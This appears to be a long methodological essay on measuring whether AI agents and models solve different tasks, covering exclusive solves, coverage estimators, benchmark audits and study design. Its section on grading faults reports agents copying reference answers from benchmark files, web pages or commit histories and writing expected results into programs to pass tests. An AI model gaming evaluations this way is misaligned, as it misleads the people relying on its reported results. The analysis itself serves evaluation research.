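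The coding scaffold iCAT-Agent had 37 exclusive solves and mini-SWE-agent had 19, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is decent evidence that iCAT-Agent solves more tasks with this model, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that the two scaffolds complement each other.

### Tasks that nobody solved

A few runs per system may also underestimate coverage, because the systems might solve some of the tasks they all failed if they had more runs. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a site a few times and want to know how many species they missed. If they saw many species on only one visit and few on two, they probably missed others.

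The *Chao estimator* turns this into a number. As *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains, it relies on the ratio of singletons, species seen once, to doubletons, species seen twice. For tasks, let $f_1$ be the number that exactly one of $m$ runs solved and $f_2$ the number that exactly two solved. The estimated number of solvable tasks still missing is

$$\hat f_0 = \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

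The formula follows from the chances of zero, one and two successes in $m$ runs, when each run succeeds with probability $p$:

$$(1-p)^m, \qquad mp(1-p)^{m-1}, \qquad \tfrac{m(m-1)}{2}p^2(1-p)^{m-2}$$

The first probability times the third equals $\frac{m-1}{2m}$ times the square of the second, whatever the value of $p$. If every solvable task is equally hard, the expected counts satisfy the same equation, and rearranging it gives the estimator. If some tasks are harder than others, the true number missing is larger than the estimate on average. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to musical repertoires, therefore treats the result as a minimum. It also notes that researchers can use the estimator without knowing how common each species is.

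In the security matrix, three challenges had one solve and two had exactly two. With four runs per challenge, the estimate is

$$\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{3^2}{2\times 2} \approx 1.7$$

So at least about two of the 16 unsolved challenges were probably solvable, which would mean that the 17 solved ones were at most 91% of all solvable challenges.

The estimate is fragile because the counts are so small. It would have dropped to 0.5 if one more scaffold had solved one of the three singletons, and risen to 6 if one scaffold had missed one of the two doubletons.

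The method also assumes that the runs are interchangeable, and these four came from different scaffolds. Differences between scaffolds push the estimate up, while differences between tasks push it down. If each scaffold always solved a few tasks that the others never did, there would be many singletons even with nothing left to find. The estimate for a mixed group is therefore no longer a guaranteed minimum. It also depends on every solve being genuine, because one false success can add a singleton.

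Later campaigns with the same model solved six of the 16 challenges, three of them without a new scaffold or shared notes. Even those three exceed 1.7, which is consistent with 1.7 being a minimum but shows that four runs gave little information about the likely total.

A related method, the *Good–Turing estimate*, predicts how often the next observation will be something new. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* gives it as the number of singletons, or items observed exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. The four scaffolds made 47 solves, and three were of challenges solved only once, so about 6% of further solves should be of new challenges. For Mistral Vibe's ten solves, this predicts 0.6 new challenges, and there was one.

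*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge hasn't yet appeared in its outputs. It also counts items that appeared three or more times, which makes long extrapolations steadier. Its experiments used samples of about 100,000, so they are weak evidence that the method would work on a matrix with 47 solves.

### The FrontierMath ceiling

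In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many FrontierMath problems the models of the time could solve with unlimited attempts. It started with 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | |
| 2 | 101 | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 2.1 points |
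| 32 | 134 | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of GPT-5 runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before. If that continued, the next doubling would add half a point and later ones nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, had solved 142 problems in 16 runs. By the same extrapolation, it would gain about six more percentage points with further runs.

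Epoch AI then added these gains to the 57% of problems that at least one model had already solved. Further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent brought the total to 64%. It rose to 70% on the assumption that all the other models together could add as much as ChatGPT Agent. The estimate was meant to be generous, because it assumed that none of these gains would overlap. But the extrapolations rested on only a few doublings, and Epoch AI acknowledged that the curve might keep rising very slowly instead of levelling off.

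Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each. It solved none. Counting earlier attempts, GPT-5 had failed each problem 132 times, which puts the upper limit on its success probability for any one of them at about 2%. Epoch AI concluded that there was no "gold mine" of problems that 100 more attempts would solve, but ten problems are a small sample for that conclusion. Even if 100 more attempts would have solved about 30 of the 125 unsolved problems, enough to raise coverage by ten percentage points, a random ten would have missed all 30 about one time in 20.

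A very low chance of solving a problem is also hard to distinguish from zero. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would need 709 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving it, yet Epoch AI would count the problem as within reach.

Newer models passed 70% within eight months. On the original problems, Epoch AI reported a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, still below the ceiling. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 of a revised benchmark. Epoch AI had revised it because an audit found errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in Tiers 1–3. In 2025, Epoch AI had known of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10%. A problem with a wrong answer key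 can look impossible however many runs a model gets.

The revised private set has 285 problems, so Claude Fable 5 solved about 248. Runs in the 2025 pool had solved at most 165 of those, so at least 83, a third of its solves, were new. Some of the new solves came from better models and some from corrected answers, in unknown proportions. None came from making the older models' occasional successes more reliable.

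Tier 4 changed even faster. When it launched in July 2025, all models' runs combined had solved only three of its problems, and Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in September 2026. Extrapolating from repeated runs can at best estimate the limit for the systems that were run.

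### Designing a study

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether four systems are worth combining. A sound study would go through these steps:

1. Fix the systems, tasks and limits in advance, then run every system several times on every task, for example five. If system $a$ succeeds in $c_a$ of its $n$ runs at a task, the average coverage from one run of each system is $1-\prod_a(1-c_a/n)$. The mean over all tasks is the coverage of the mix.
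2. Give the best single system as many runs as the whole mix. One run each of four systems should compete with four runs of the best one, and all 20 runs with 20. If prices differ, match the spending as well. Choose that system using separate tasks.
3. Shuffle the system labels within each task. Take the task's 20 results, deal them out again at random, five to each system, and recalculate the mix's coverage. Repeat this a few thousand times. If the systems are interchangeable, the real coverage should look like a typical shuffled one. It will be higher if particular systems account for most of the successes on particular tasks.
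4. Simulate systems that differ only in ability. The shuffle also detects a system that is simply stronger on everything. To check for specialties, fit an ability-only baseline such as the Rasch model, generate many artificial sets of results from it, and count how often the mix beats the repeated best system by as much as it really did.
5. Resample the results to see how uncertain the mix's lead is. Drawing new sets of runs within each task shows how much the lead might change if someone repeated the study on the same tasks. Drawing new sets of tasks, with repeats allowed, shows how much it might change on other tasks of the same kind.

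When tasks are resampled, all the systems' results for a task should stay together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates that matched differences between systems have less uncertainty than their separate scores. Resampling both tasks and runs gives a conservative interval, because each task's recorded results already include random variation between runs.

Resampled runs also contain duplicates, and a duplicate adds no newly solved tasks. Repeated runs of the best system therefore look less useful than they are, while the average coverage from one run of each system is unaffected. The buyer should take the spread from the resampled results but the size of the lead from the original runs.

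Five rounds of the four security scaffolds would cost about $44,000 at the study's prices, and the 15 extra runs needed to bring Codex up to 20 would cost another $26,000.

The shuffle also shows why one run per cell isn't enough. With a single run of each system, it can't change the number of exclusive solves, because a task with one success still has one success whichever system gets it. (If the statistic is the difference between two systems' scores instead, the shuffle is equivalent to McNemar's test.) With several runs, an uneven split becomes informative. Suppose one system solves a task every time and another never does. If the two were really interchangeable on that task, and half of their combined runs succeeded, the chance of such a clean split in either direction would be:

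| Runs of each system | Chance of a clean split |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.001% |

A single task needs at least four runs per system for the shuffle to give a p-value below 5%. A benchmark with many tasks needs more, because some clean splits will occur by luck. If only one run succeeds across all systems, shuffling the results can never show anything unusual, because that success had to belong to some system.

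### More runs or more tasks?

Extra runs reduce uncertainty about the tasks already in the benchmark. Only extra tasks can greatly reduce uncertainty about other work of the same kind. Suppose a system has a 90% chance on half of all such tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. The *standard error*, the typical size of the error from luck, in its measured score would be:

| | As a measure of these tasks | As a measure of all such tasks |
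|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, ten runs each | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |

The last two rows use the same number of runs. They are equally good for measuring performance on these tasks, but the larger task set is much better for predicting performance on new ones. With five runs per task in this example, the luck of individual runs accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the score as an estimate of performance on all such tasks. Once a study has enough runs to separate specialists from copies, it should therefore spend most of any further budget on new tasks, if they are available.

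Showing that a system has a specialty takes more tasks as well as more runs. If a system seems unusually good at cryptography because it alone solved one cryptography challenge, running that challenge 50 more times can confirm the solve, but only other cryptography challenges can show whether the strength is general.

Adding runs is the better option when the set of tasks is fixed, but the number needed rises quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate in a power analysis that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, while detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

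The extreme case is a team with only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Results varied more among identical runs than between the pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Making three attempts and keeping the best rule-following one still reliably produced a better program than a single attempt did. A team may therefore have enough runs to benefit from retrying but far too few to know which system is best.

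A buyer can check a few exclusive solves by rerunning only those tasks. Ten new runs of all four scaffolds on the three exclusive challenges in the security matrix would take 120 runs, compared with 1,320 for the whole matrix. The original results shouldn't count in this check, because they were used to choose the challenges. If every rival fails all ten new runs of a challenge, the chance that at least one would succeed if each ran once more is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. A single success by any rival shows that the task wasn't beyond all of them.

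## Could an exclusive solve come from a grading or set-up fault?

Rerunning an exclusive solve can show whether it was luck, but a faulty grader may accept the same wrong answer every time. The other systems may also have failed because of a crash or a missing tool. Both kinds of error can distort the number of exclusive solves much more than they distort total scores.

### Why faults collect among exclusive solves

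Suppose no system in a comparison can do a certain task, but the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $e$. If $K$ systems each attempt the task once and the grader's errors are independent, the chance that exactly one system gets credit is

$$K\,e\,(1-e)^{K-1}$$

This is the formula for exclusive solves among identical systems, with the grader's error rate in place of the success probability. With eight systems and an error rate of 1%, the chance of a false exclusive solve is 7.5% per task. A benchmark with 100 such tasks would have about seven false exclusive solves, even though the errors raise each system's score by only one task on average.

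Suppose the benchmark also has 400 feasible tasks, each system genuinely solves 300 of them, and the group has 15 genuine exclusive solves on them. The false acceptances on the impossible tasks would then make up about 0.3% of all recorded solves but a third of the exclusive ones.

Ecologists have the same problem when they identify microbes by sequencing DNA. A misread sequence can look like a new species seen only once, which inflates the number of singletons and any estimate based on it. In the security matrix, if one of the three exclusive solves were false, the Chao estimate of solvable challenges still missing would fall from 1.7 to 0.75.

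The formula assumes that errors occur at random. If a grader instead accepts any answer on one of 100 impossible tasks and grades the other 99 correctly, its average error rate is still 1%, but all eight systems get credit for that task, so there are no false exclusive solves.

### Weak tests

Coding benchmarks usually grade a repair by running tests, which may not cover everything the repair should do. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. The model also wrote plausible but wrong repairs, so that the researchers could add tests to catch them. Thirty leading entries had 11,041 repairs that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%.

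Another 3,959 repairs from the same entries had failed the original tests. If all of those and the 2,184 newly rejected repairs were wrong, the original tests had accepted about 36% of wrong repairs, far more than the 1% in the example.

Many of these errors were shared. The 2,184 rejected repairs came from 251 tasks, an average of nearly nine per task. One task involved passing a database password to another program, and the original test used only passwords stored as text. Twenty-five repairs passed that test even though they would fail on a numeric password. Weak tests like this one create false shared solves and can also hide real exclusive ones. If 26 systems pass a task and 25 of their repairs are wrong, the remaining system has an exclusive solve that the matrix doesn't show.

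The top entry lost 83 solves under the stronger tests and fell from first place to fifth. The two leading entries that Liu and colleagues compared on this benchmark had only 36 exclusive solves between them, so corrections of this size could completely change which solves are exclusive.

The number of solves judged false depends heavily on the audit. An earlier project, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 repairs. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too closely tied to the reference repair on 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests. Even with those 53 tasks left out, 1,683 repairs are still rejected.

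*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored how agents reached their repairs in 1,136 passing runs by eight models in one scaffold. It compared each run's steps with those of other successful runs on the same task, and called 122 runs (10.7%) "lucky passes" because the agent had worked in a disorderly or wasteful way. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

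A lucky pass can still be a correct repair. In 42 of the 122 runs, the agent reached a working repair through trial and error, and in 15 it took a valid but unusual approach. Another 41 runs, or 3.6% of all passes, apparently produced partial repairs that passed because the tests were incomplete. That figure is rough because the classification relied on patterns in the agent's steps rather than further tests of the repairs.

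### Flawed tasks and model graders

The number of false exclusive solves also depends on how many tasks are impossible or nearly impossible as written. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major issue in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety, and was 14% in coding. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of these major findings, so the true share is probably lower.

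Dropping the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. The systems had therefore done worse on the flagged tasks than on the others, as one would expect if many flagged tasks were close to impossible. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks, that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Some made a task unsolvable, and others led the grader to reject correct work.

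Language models that grade answers can make both kinds of error. A model grader may judge the same answer differently each time, which comes closest to the random errors in the formula. It may also consistently favour one system. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues cite research showing that an answer's length can bias model graders. A system that writes longer answers could then be credited with false exclusive solves that a second grading by the same model wouldn't remove.

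### Answers found online or in the environment

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks on their leaderboard for shortcuts and breakdowns. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the reference answer in the benchmark's files on the hosting site Hugging Face or in a paper online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

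Kapoor and colleagues also found a leak in the official example-based agent for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. Its file of worked examples included real test tasks, so any model using that agent scaffold could have gained exclusive solves from the leak. They had already spent about $1,000 on these runs and discarded the results.

A system can also find answers in its working environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Leaked flags may likewise explain why the security study's union fell from 29 challenges to 17.

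Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often web searches turned up the answers to medical questions. They ran an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch with and without search:

| Benchmark | Score without search | Score with search | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
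| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |

MedMCQA is an older benchmark, and many websites reproduce its questions. When a search exposed an answer, the agent was right more than 95% of the time. If the questions with exposed answers were no harder than the rest, leaks would account for about six of the 15 points that search added on MedMCQA. On MedXpertQA, the detected leaks can explain at most 0.9 of the 12 points that search added.

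Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. That matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and its score on those whose search results contained no suspicious sites. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, which could explain the gap. On MedQA, another of their benchmarks, the same comparison gives a small difference in the opposite direction.

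### Strict tests and memorised repairs

An overly strict test can also produce an exclusive solve. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. Correct repairs that use another name fail, so a system that happens to choose the right name may be the only one to pass.

Some systems may know such details from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, added the parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording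 of some tasks.

A memorised repair produces an exclusive solve only if the other systems haven't memorised it too. Liu and colleagues found no detectable relationship between a task's age and how often the top ten entries solved it. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because every task comes from a benchmark released in 2023, and even the newest could have been in later models' training data.

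OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The faults include tests that demand unstated details and tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Human reviewers chose incomplete tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated reviewers put the figure at 4.1%.

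### Rivals that never had a fair attempt

Suppose two systems would each solve all 100 tasks if no runs crashed, but 5% of their runs crash. The chance that exactly one of them crashes on a task is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$, so on average they will have 9.5 false exclusive solves. With four such systems, three would have to crash on the same task to produce a false exclusive solve, so these would almost disappear. But in a group of any size, a task that only two members can solve still has a 9.5% chance of looking exclusive.

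Crashes can be hard to see in the results. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent may stop without reporting an error when it reaches a provider's usage limit, and the benchmark then records a wrong answer. On the three benchmarks whose transcripts they searched, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The researchers couldn't establish how many of those tasks the agents would have solved without the obstacles.

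Instructions can have a similar effect. Agents on AssistantBench were instructed not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, declined to answer even after finding the right information. If a less cautious model answered correctly, its exclusive solve would reflect a difference in how the models interpreted the instruction rather than in what they could find.

Some blanks in a matrix are missing verdicts rather than failures. Liu and colleagues counted missing verdicts on SWE-bench as unsolved, following the leaderboard's convention. That is reasonable for a total score, but a task with a missing verdict should count as an exclusive solve only provisionally. Recorded verdicts can also be wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, report that UTBoost found faults in the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and that fixing them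 changed 79 verdicts on the Verified set.

Unequal limits are harder to judge. In the security study, CAI had a $10 spending limit, so it could not solve a challenge that would have cost $15. The comparison is fair if a buyer would use CAI with the same limit, but if the limit was only the researchers' choice, another scaffold's exclusive solve may reflect a larger budget. Similarly, an agent with web search would probably have many exclusive solves over the same agent without it, and those solves would be useful to a buyer whose work allows searching.

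Settings with the same name may not be equal either. Kapoor and colleagues used software that set "high" reasoning effort to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its own "high" setting means. One provider also replaced a model with a newer version under the same name, so runs before and after the change tested different systems.

### Checking exclusive solves

Most comparisons have so few exclusive solves that someone can read every transcript. A reader can see whether the system downloaded the answer, wrote an expected result into its program or used a name the task never mentioned. Transcripts also help expose faulty tasks. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues gave their auditor transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, human reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 sampled major findings.

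Rerunning the solve is a good check for random grading errors, since a grader that accepts 1% of wrong answers at random is unlikely to accept two in a row. It doesn't catch weak tests, leaked answers or memorised repairs, which can give the same result every time.

Researchers should also check the other systems' failures. In a comparison of eight systems, that means reading seven transcripts for each exclusive solve. If a system crashed, lacked a file it needed or gave a correct answer that the grader rejected, researchers should fix the fault and rerun or regrade the attempt.

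Careful reading doesn't always show whether a solve came from a fault. The model that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used to detect leaked answers missed about one in six on the benchmark where they measured its miss rate, and memorisation may leave no trace in a transcript. Human reviewers are often unsure. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 77 suspicious SWE-bench repairs in which reviewers judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. In another study, five professional developers assessed each of 189 repairs, and all five agreed on only 118.

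Checking only the exclusive solves introduces a bias. Suppose A and B are near-copies that share five false solves, while C, a different kind of system, has five false solves on other tasks. The check would remove C's five but leave the five that A and B share, which lowers C's score relative to theirs even though all three systems had the same number of errors.

This kind of check can also only reduce the number of exclusive solves. It can't find tasks where one of two recorded solves is false, or tasks with no recorded solves where the grader rejected a correct answer. Correcting either error would add an exclusive solve.

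To limit the bias, researchers can regrade every system whenever they correct a task's tests. They can also have reviewers check a random sample of shared solves and failures without knowing which system produced each one. Researchers need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, but it had chosen problems that its o3 model often failed, so that rate doesn't apply to all 500. Likewise, if three of ten exclusive solves are false, the error rate among shared solves could be much lower.

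## Do current AI systems solve different tasks?

Published studies reach opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues conclude from SWE-bench results that the leading coding agents solve the same problems and leave "little complementarity to exploit". In *KWBench*, Maloo (2026) tested language models on professional judgement and found that the best two had less than a third of their solved tasks in common. Maloo concludes that no single model covers the full range of tasks.

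Three other comparisons help explain the disagreement. *CWE-bench* gave each agent four runs at repairing security flaws. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Rui Liu, 2026) compared a strong model coding alone with the same model managing a weaker one. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) had models attempt visual puzzles through text, images and code.

| Study | Compared | Tasks | Runs per task | Grader | Best alone | Union |
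|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 | Software tests | 396 | 449 |
| Maloo | Eight models in one set-up | 223 | 3, keeping only the best run | A language model | 61 | 113 |
| *CWE-bench* | Three leading agents | 250 | 4 | Security and software tests | 198 | 226 |
| Rui Liu | Two ways of using one strong model | 50 | 1 | Software tests | 32 | 33 |
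| Land | Text, image and code attempts | 130 | 8 to 11 | Exact match | 95 | 108 |

Together, KWBench's models solve 85% more tasks than the best one does alone, compared with 13% more for the ten coding agents. KWBench's models look far more complementary by this measure, but the best coding agent already solves 79% of the tasks, so the others can add at most 26% to its total, however different they are.

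The order reverses when the measure is the share of the leader's failures that another system solved. That share was about half on SWE-bench Verified (53 of 104) and about a third on KWBench (52 of 162).

### SWE-bench: strong overlap

Liu and colleagues measure overlap with a *nesting coefficient*, the share of the lower-scoring system's solves that the higher-scoring one also achieved. If $A$ solved at least as many tasks as $B$, it is

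$$\text{nesting}(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_B|}$$

A value of 1 means that $B$ has no exclusive solves against $A$. The top two entries have a coefficient of 378/396, or 0.95. Among the 16 entries with at least 370 solves, the median coefficient over all pairs is 0.935.

Their baseline is $|S_A|/n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks. This is the overlap expected if each system solved a random selection of the tasks, and its median for the same pairs is 0.774. It is a weak test because it treats every task as equally hard. When some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, any two competent systems will overlap more than the baseline predicts.

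Two runs of the same agent are a better baseline, and LayerLens's runs of Qwen3.7 Max have a nesting coefficient of 0.94. Leading entries from different teams overlap about as much as these runs do. This comparison supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion better than their own baseline does, although it uses repeated runs of only one agent.

The top ten entries differ on 164 of the 500 tasks. Together they solved 10.6 percentage points more of the tasks than the best entry alone. By comparison, Devstral-2, an agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran repeatedly, gained 12.7 percentage points on the same benchmark when going from one run to five.

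Combining ten agents recovered a larger share of missed tasks than repeating one. Devstral-2's extra runs solved 35% of the tasks an average run had missed, while the other nine entries solved 51% of the tasks the leader had missed. They also had more runs in which to do it. Devstral-2 started at 63.5%, so it had more left to gain, and its gain doesn't show that repeating one agent beats combining ten.

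The two gains are also measured from different baselines. Devstral-2's is measured from its average run, and the other from the best of ten entries, whose score probably includes some luck. The second gain is 12.5 points when measured from the top ten's average of 77.3%. A fair comparison would need ten runs of one of the leading agents.

The audit is also out of date. Liu and colleagues downloaded the results in July 2026, but the entries come from 2023 to 2025, and each has only one run.

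A newer robotics study, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), shows a similar pattern. It ran ten models once on each of 157 planning tasks. OpenAI's Astra solved 126 tasks, and 142 were solved by at least one model, so the other nine models together solved 16 of the 31 tasks that Astra failed. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon solved 137 between them.

### KWBench: wide differences

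Each of KWBench's 223 tasks presents a workplace situation and requires a document or a decision. Often the hard part is recognising what kind of problem the situation poses. In one task, the model must draft an improvement plan for a disruptive engineer who once sued a former employer. The rubric requires the model to recognise that the plan may become evidence in court.

*Models Solve Different Tasks*, a page on the KWBench benchmark's website, lists how many of the top eight models passed each task. To pass a task, a response must meet all of its mandatory criteria, of which there are about five. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, including 26 that both passed.

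Low pass rates alone would produce many exclusive solves. The table compares the real counts with two calculations. The first keeps each model's real number of passes but treats all tasks as equally hard. The second is for a single system run eight times, whose success probabilities follow a beta distribution fitted to the average and spread of the real counts.

| Models that passed the task | None | One | Two | Three to seven | All eight |
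|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real results | 110 | 44 | 22 | 45 | 2 |
| Equally hard tasks | 47 | 81 | 61 | 34 | 0 |
| One system run eight times | 114 | 36 | 22 | 48 | 3 |

If all the tasks were equally hard, there would be 81 exclusive solves instead of 44. The models therefore succeed and fail on the same tasks far more often than their pass rates alone would imply. Eight runs of the imaginary single system would produce 36 exclusive solves, which is close to the real count, so we can't tell from these counts whether the results came from eight different models or eight runs of one.

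That calculation doesn't show that any real model varies that much between runs. Maloo ran every model three times and kept the run with the highest total score, so each model still has only one result per task. A model's best and worst runs typically differed by one to three percentage points in total score.

If results on different tasks are independent, that spread is consistent with two runs of an average model disagreeing on anywhere from about 5 to 47 tasks. Pairs of different models from the top eight disagreed on an average of 42.5 tasks, so noise could account for anything from a small part of the differences to nearly all of them. The two discarded runs of each model could show how much is noise.

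Independent random failures would make the top models overlap less in the tasks they pass. KWBench argues the reverse to rule out noise, saying that random failures would make the models overlap heavily because they would all be "rolling the same dice". If the passes of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were two random selections of tasks, they would share about 13, half the actual number.

Maloo's breakdown by subject is better evidence. The tasks that Opus 4.6 passed and GPT-5.4 failed tended to involve hidden incentives or patterns in raw data, while those with the opposite result tended to involve leadership dilemmas or market entry. But the groups are small, with six leadership tasks and four on market entry, and with so many possible subjects, a pattern found afterwards could be due to chance.

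The grader also adds uncertainty. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the eight models, judged every criterion, and Maloo acknowledges that using a single judge is a limitation. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of satisfied criteria at random, it will fail about 23% of responses that satisfy all five of their criteria. GPT-5.4 missed exactly one mandatory criterion on 77 tasks, which is more tasks than it passed, so small changes in the judge's strictness could change many results.

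### Comparing pairs on the same scale

The nesting coefficient tends to fall with the systems' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the median is 0.935 for the leading entries, 0.828 for entries that solved 200 to 299 tasks, and 0.712 for those that solved 100 to 199. The KWBench leaders passed 27% and 21% of their tasks, which would put them in or near that last group, but their coefficient is only 0.55. Low scores could therefore account for more than half of the difference between the KWBench and SWE-bench leaders, though probably not all of it.

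*Error consistency* makes pairs with different scores easier to compare. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, credit the measure to Geirhos and colleagues. Let $c$ be the share of tasks on which two systems both succeed or both fail. If their scores are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the share to expect from unrelated results is

$$c_0 = s_As_B + (1-s_A)(1-s_B)$$

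Error consistency is then

$$\kappa = \frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

It is 0 when two systems agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks.

*RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 84 robot tasks, provides another pair with low scores. The published counts give these values:

| Pair | Solved | Both solved | Nesting | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
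| Two SWE-bench leaders | 396 and 396 of 500 | 378 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.7 Max run twice on SWE-bench | 364 and 353 of 500 | about 332 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Managed pair and strong model alone | 32 and 29 of 50 | 28 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Astra and Opus 5.5 on RobotWorld | 16 and 13 of 84 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on KWBench | 61 and 47 of 223 | 26 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The KWBench pair still agrees least, with an error consistency of 0.32. Interpreting that figure would require the error consistency between two runs of the same model on KWBench. If the same-model value were about 0.8, the two models would have real specialties, but if it were about 0.35, most of their differences would be luck.

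Combining many models doesn't always produce a large gain when scores are low. On RobotWorld, Astra and Opus 5.5 solved 21 tasks between them, and three other models added none. Those three solved only one or two tasks each, so they had little chance to add any.

### Studies with several runs per system

In four runs per task on CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon solved 198, 197 and 193 of the 250 tasks at least once. All three solved 159 of the tasks, and 226 were solved by at least one system. The benchmark's report suggests combining agents, but it compares 12 runs of the group with four runs of Claude, so some of the group's advantage may come from the extra runs.

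A beta distribution fitted to Claude's pass@1 and pass@4 gives a rough estimate of 213 tasks solved in 12 runs. The mix's 12 runs cost more than Claude's, at about $33 per task. For the same money, Claude could make about 18 runs and would solve about 217 tasks. By this estimate, the mix is still nine tasks ahead, which would reflect underlying complementarity. But extrapolating from four runs to 18 is uncertain, and a slightly different curve could remove the lead.

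The agents also differ in consistency across repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra passed all four runs on 138 tasks, more than any other agent, and had mixed results on only 44. Claude passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. Claude solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude never did. The estimate for Claude suggests that four more runs would have solved about ten more tasks, so chance alone probably doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's 17.

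Some of these differences may not reflect skill at security work. CWE-bench counts a refusal by the model's provider as a failure, so a safety filter that blocks one model every time could give other models exclusive solves.

In the same study, different agents led on different types of weakness. Of the ten types, Claude led three outright, GPT-6 Astra three, Gemini two and Muse Wonder one, with one tie. But each type has only 17 to 40 tasks, so we would expect a similar split even among four equally good agents with no specialties.

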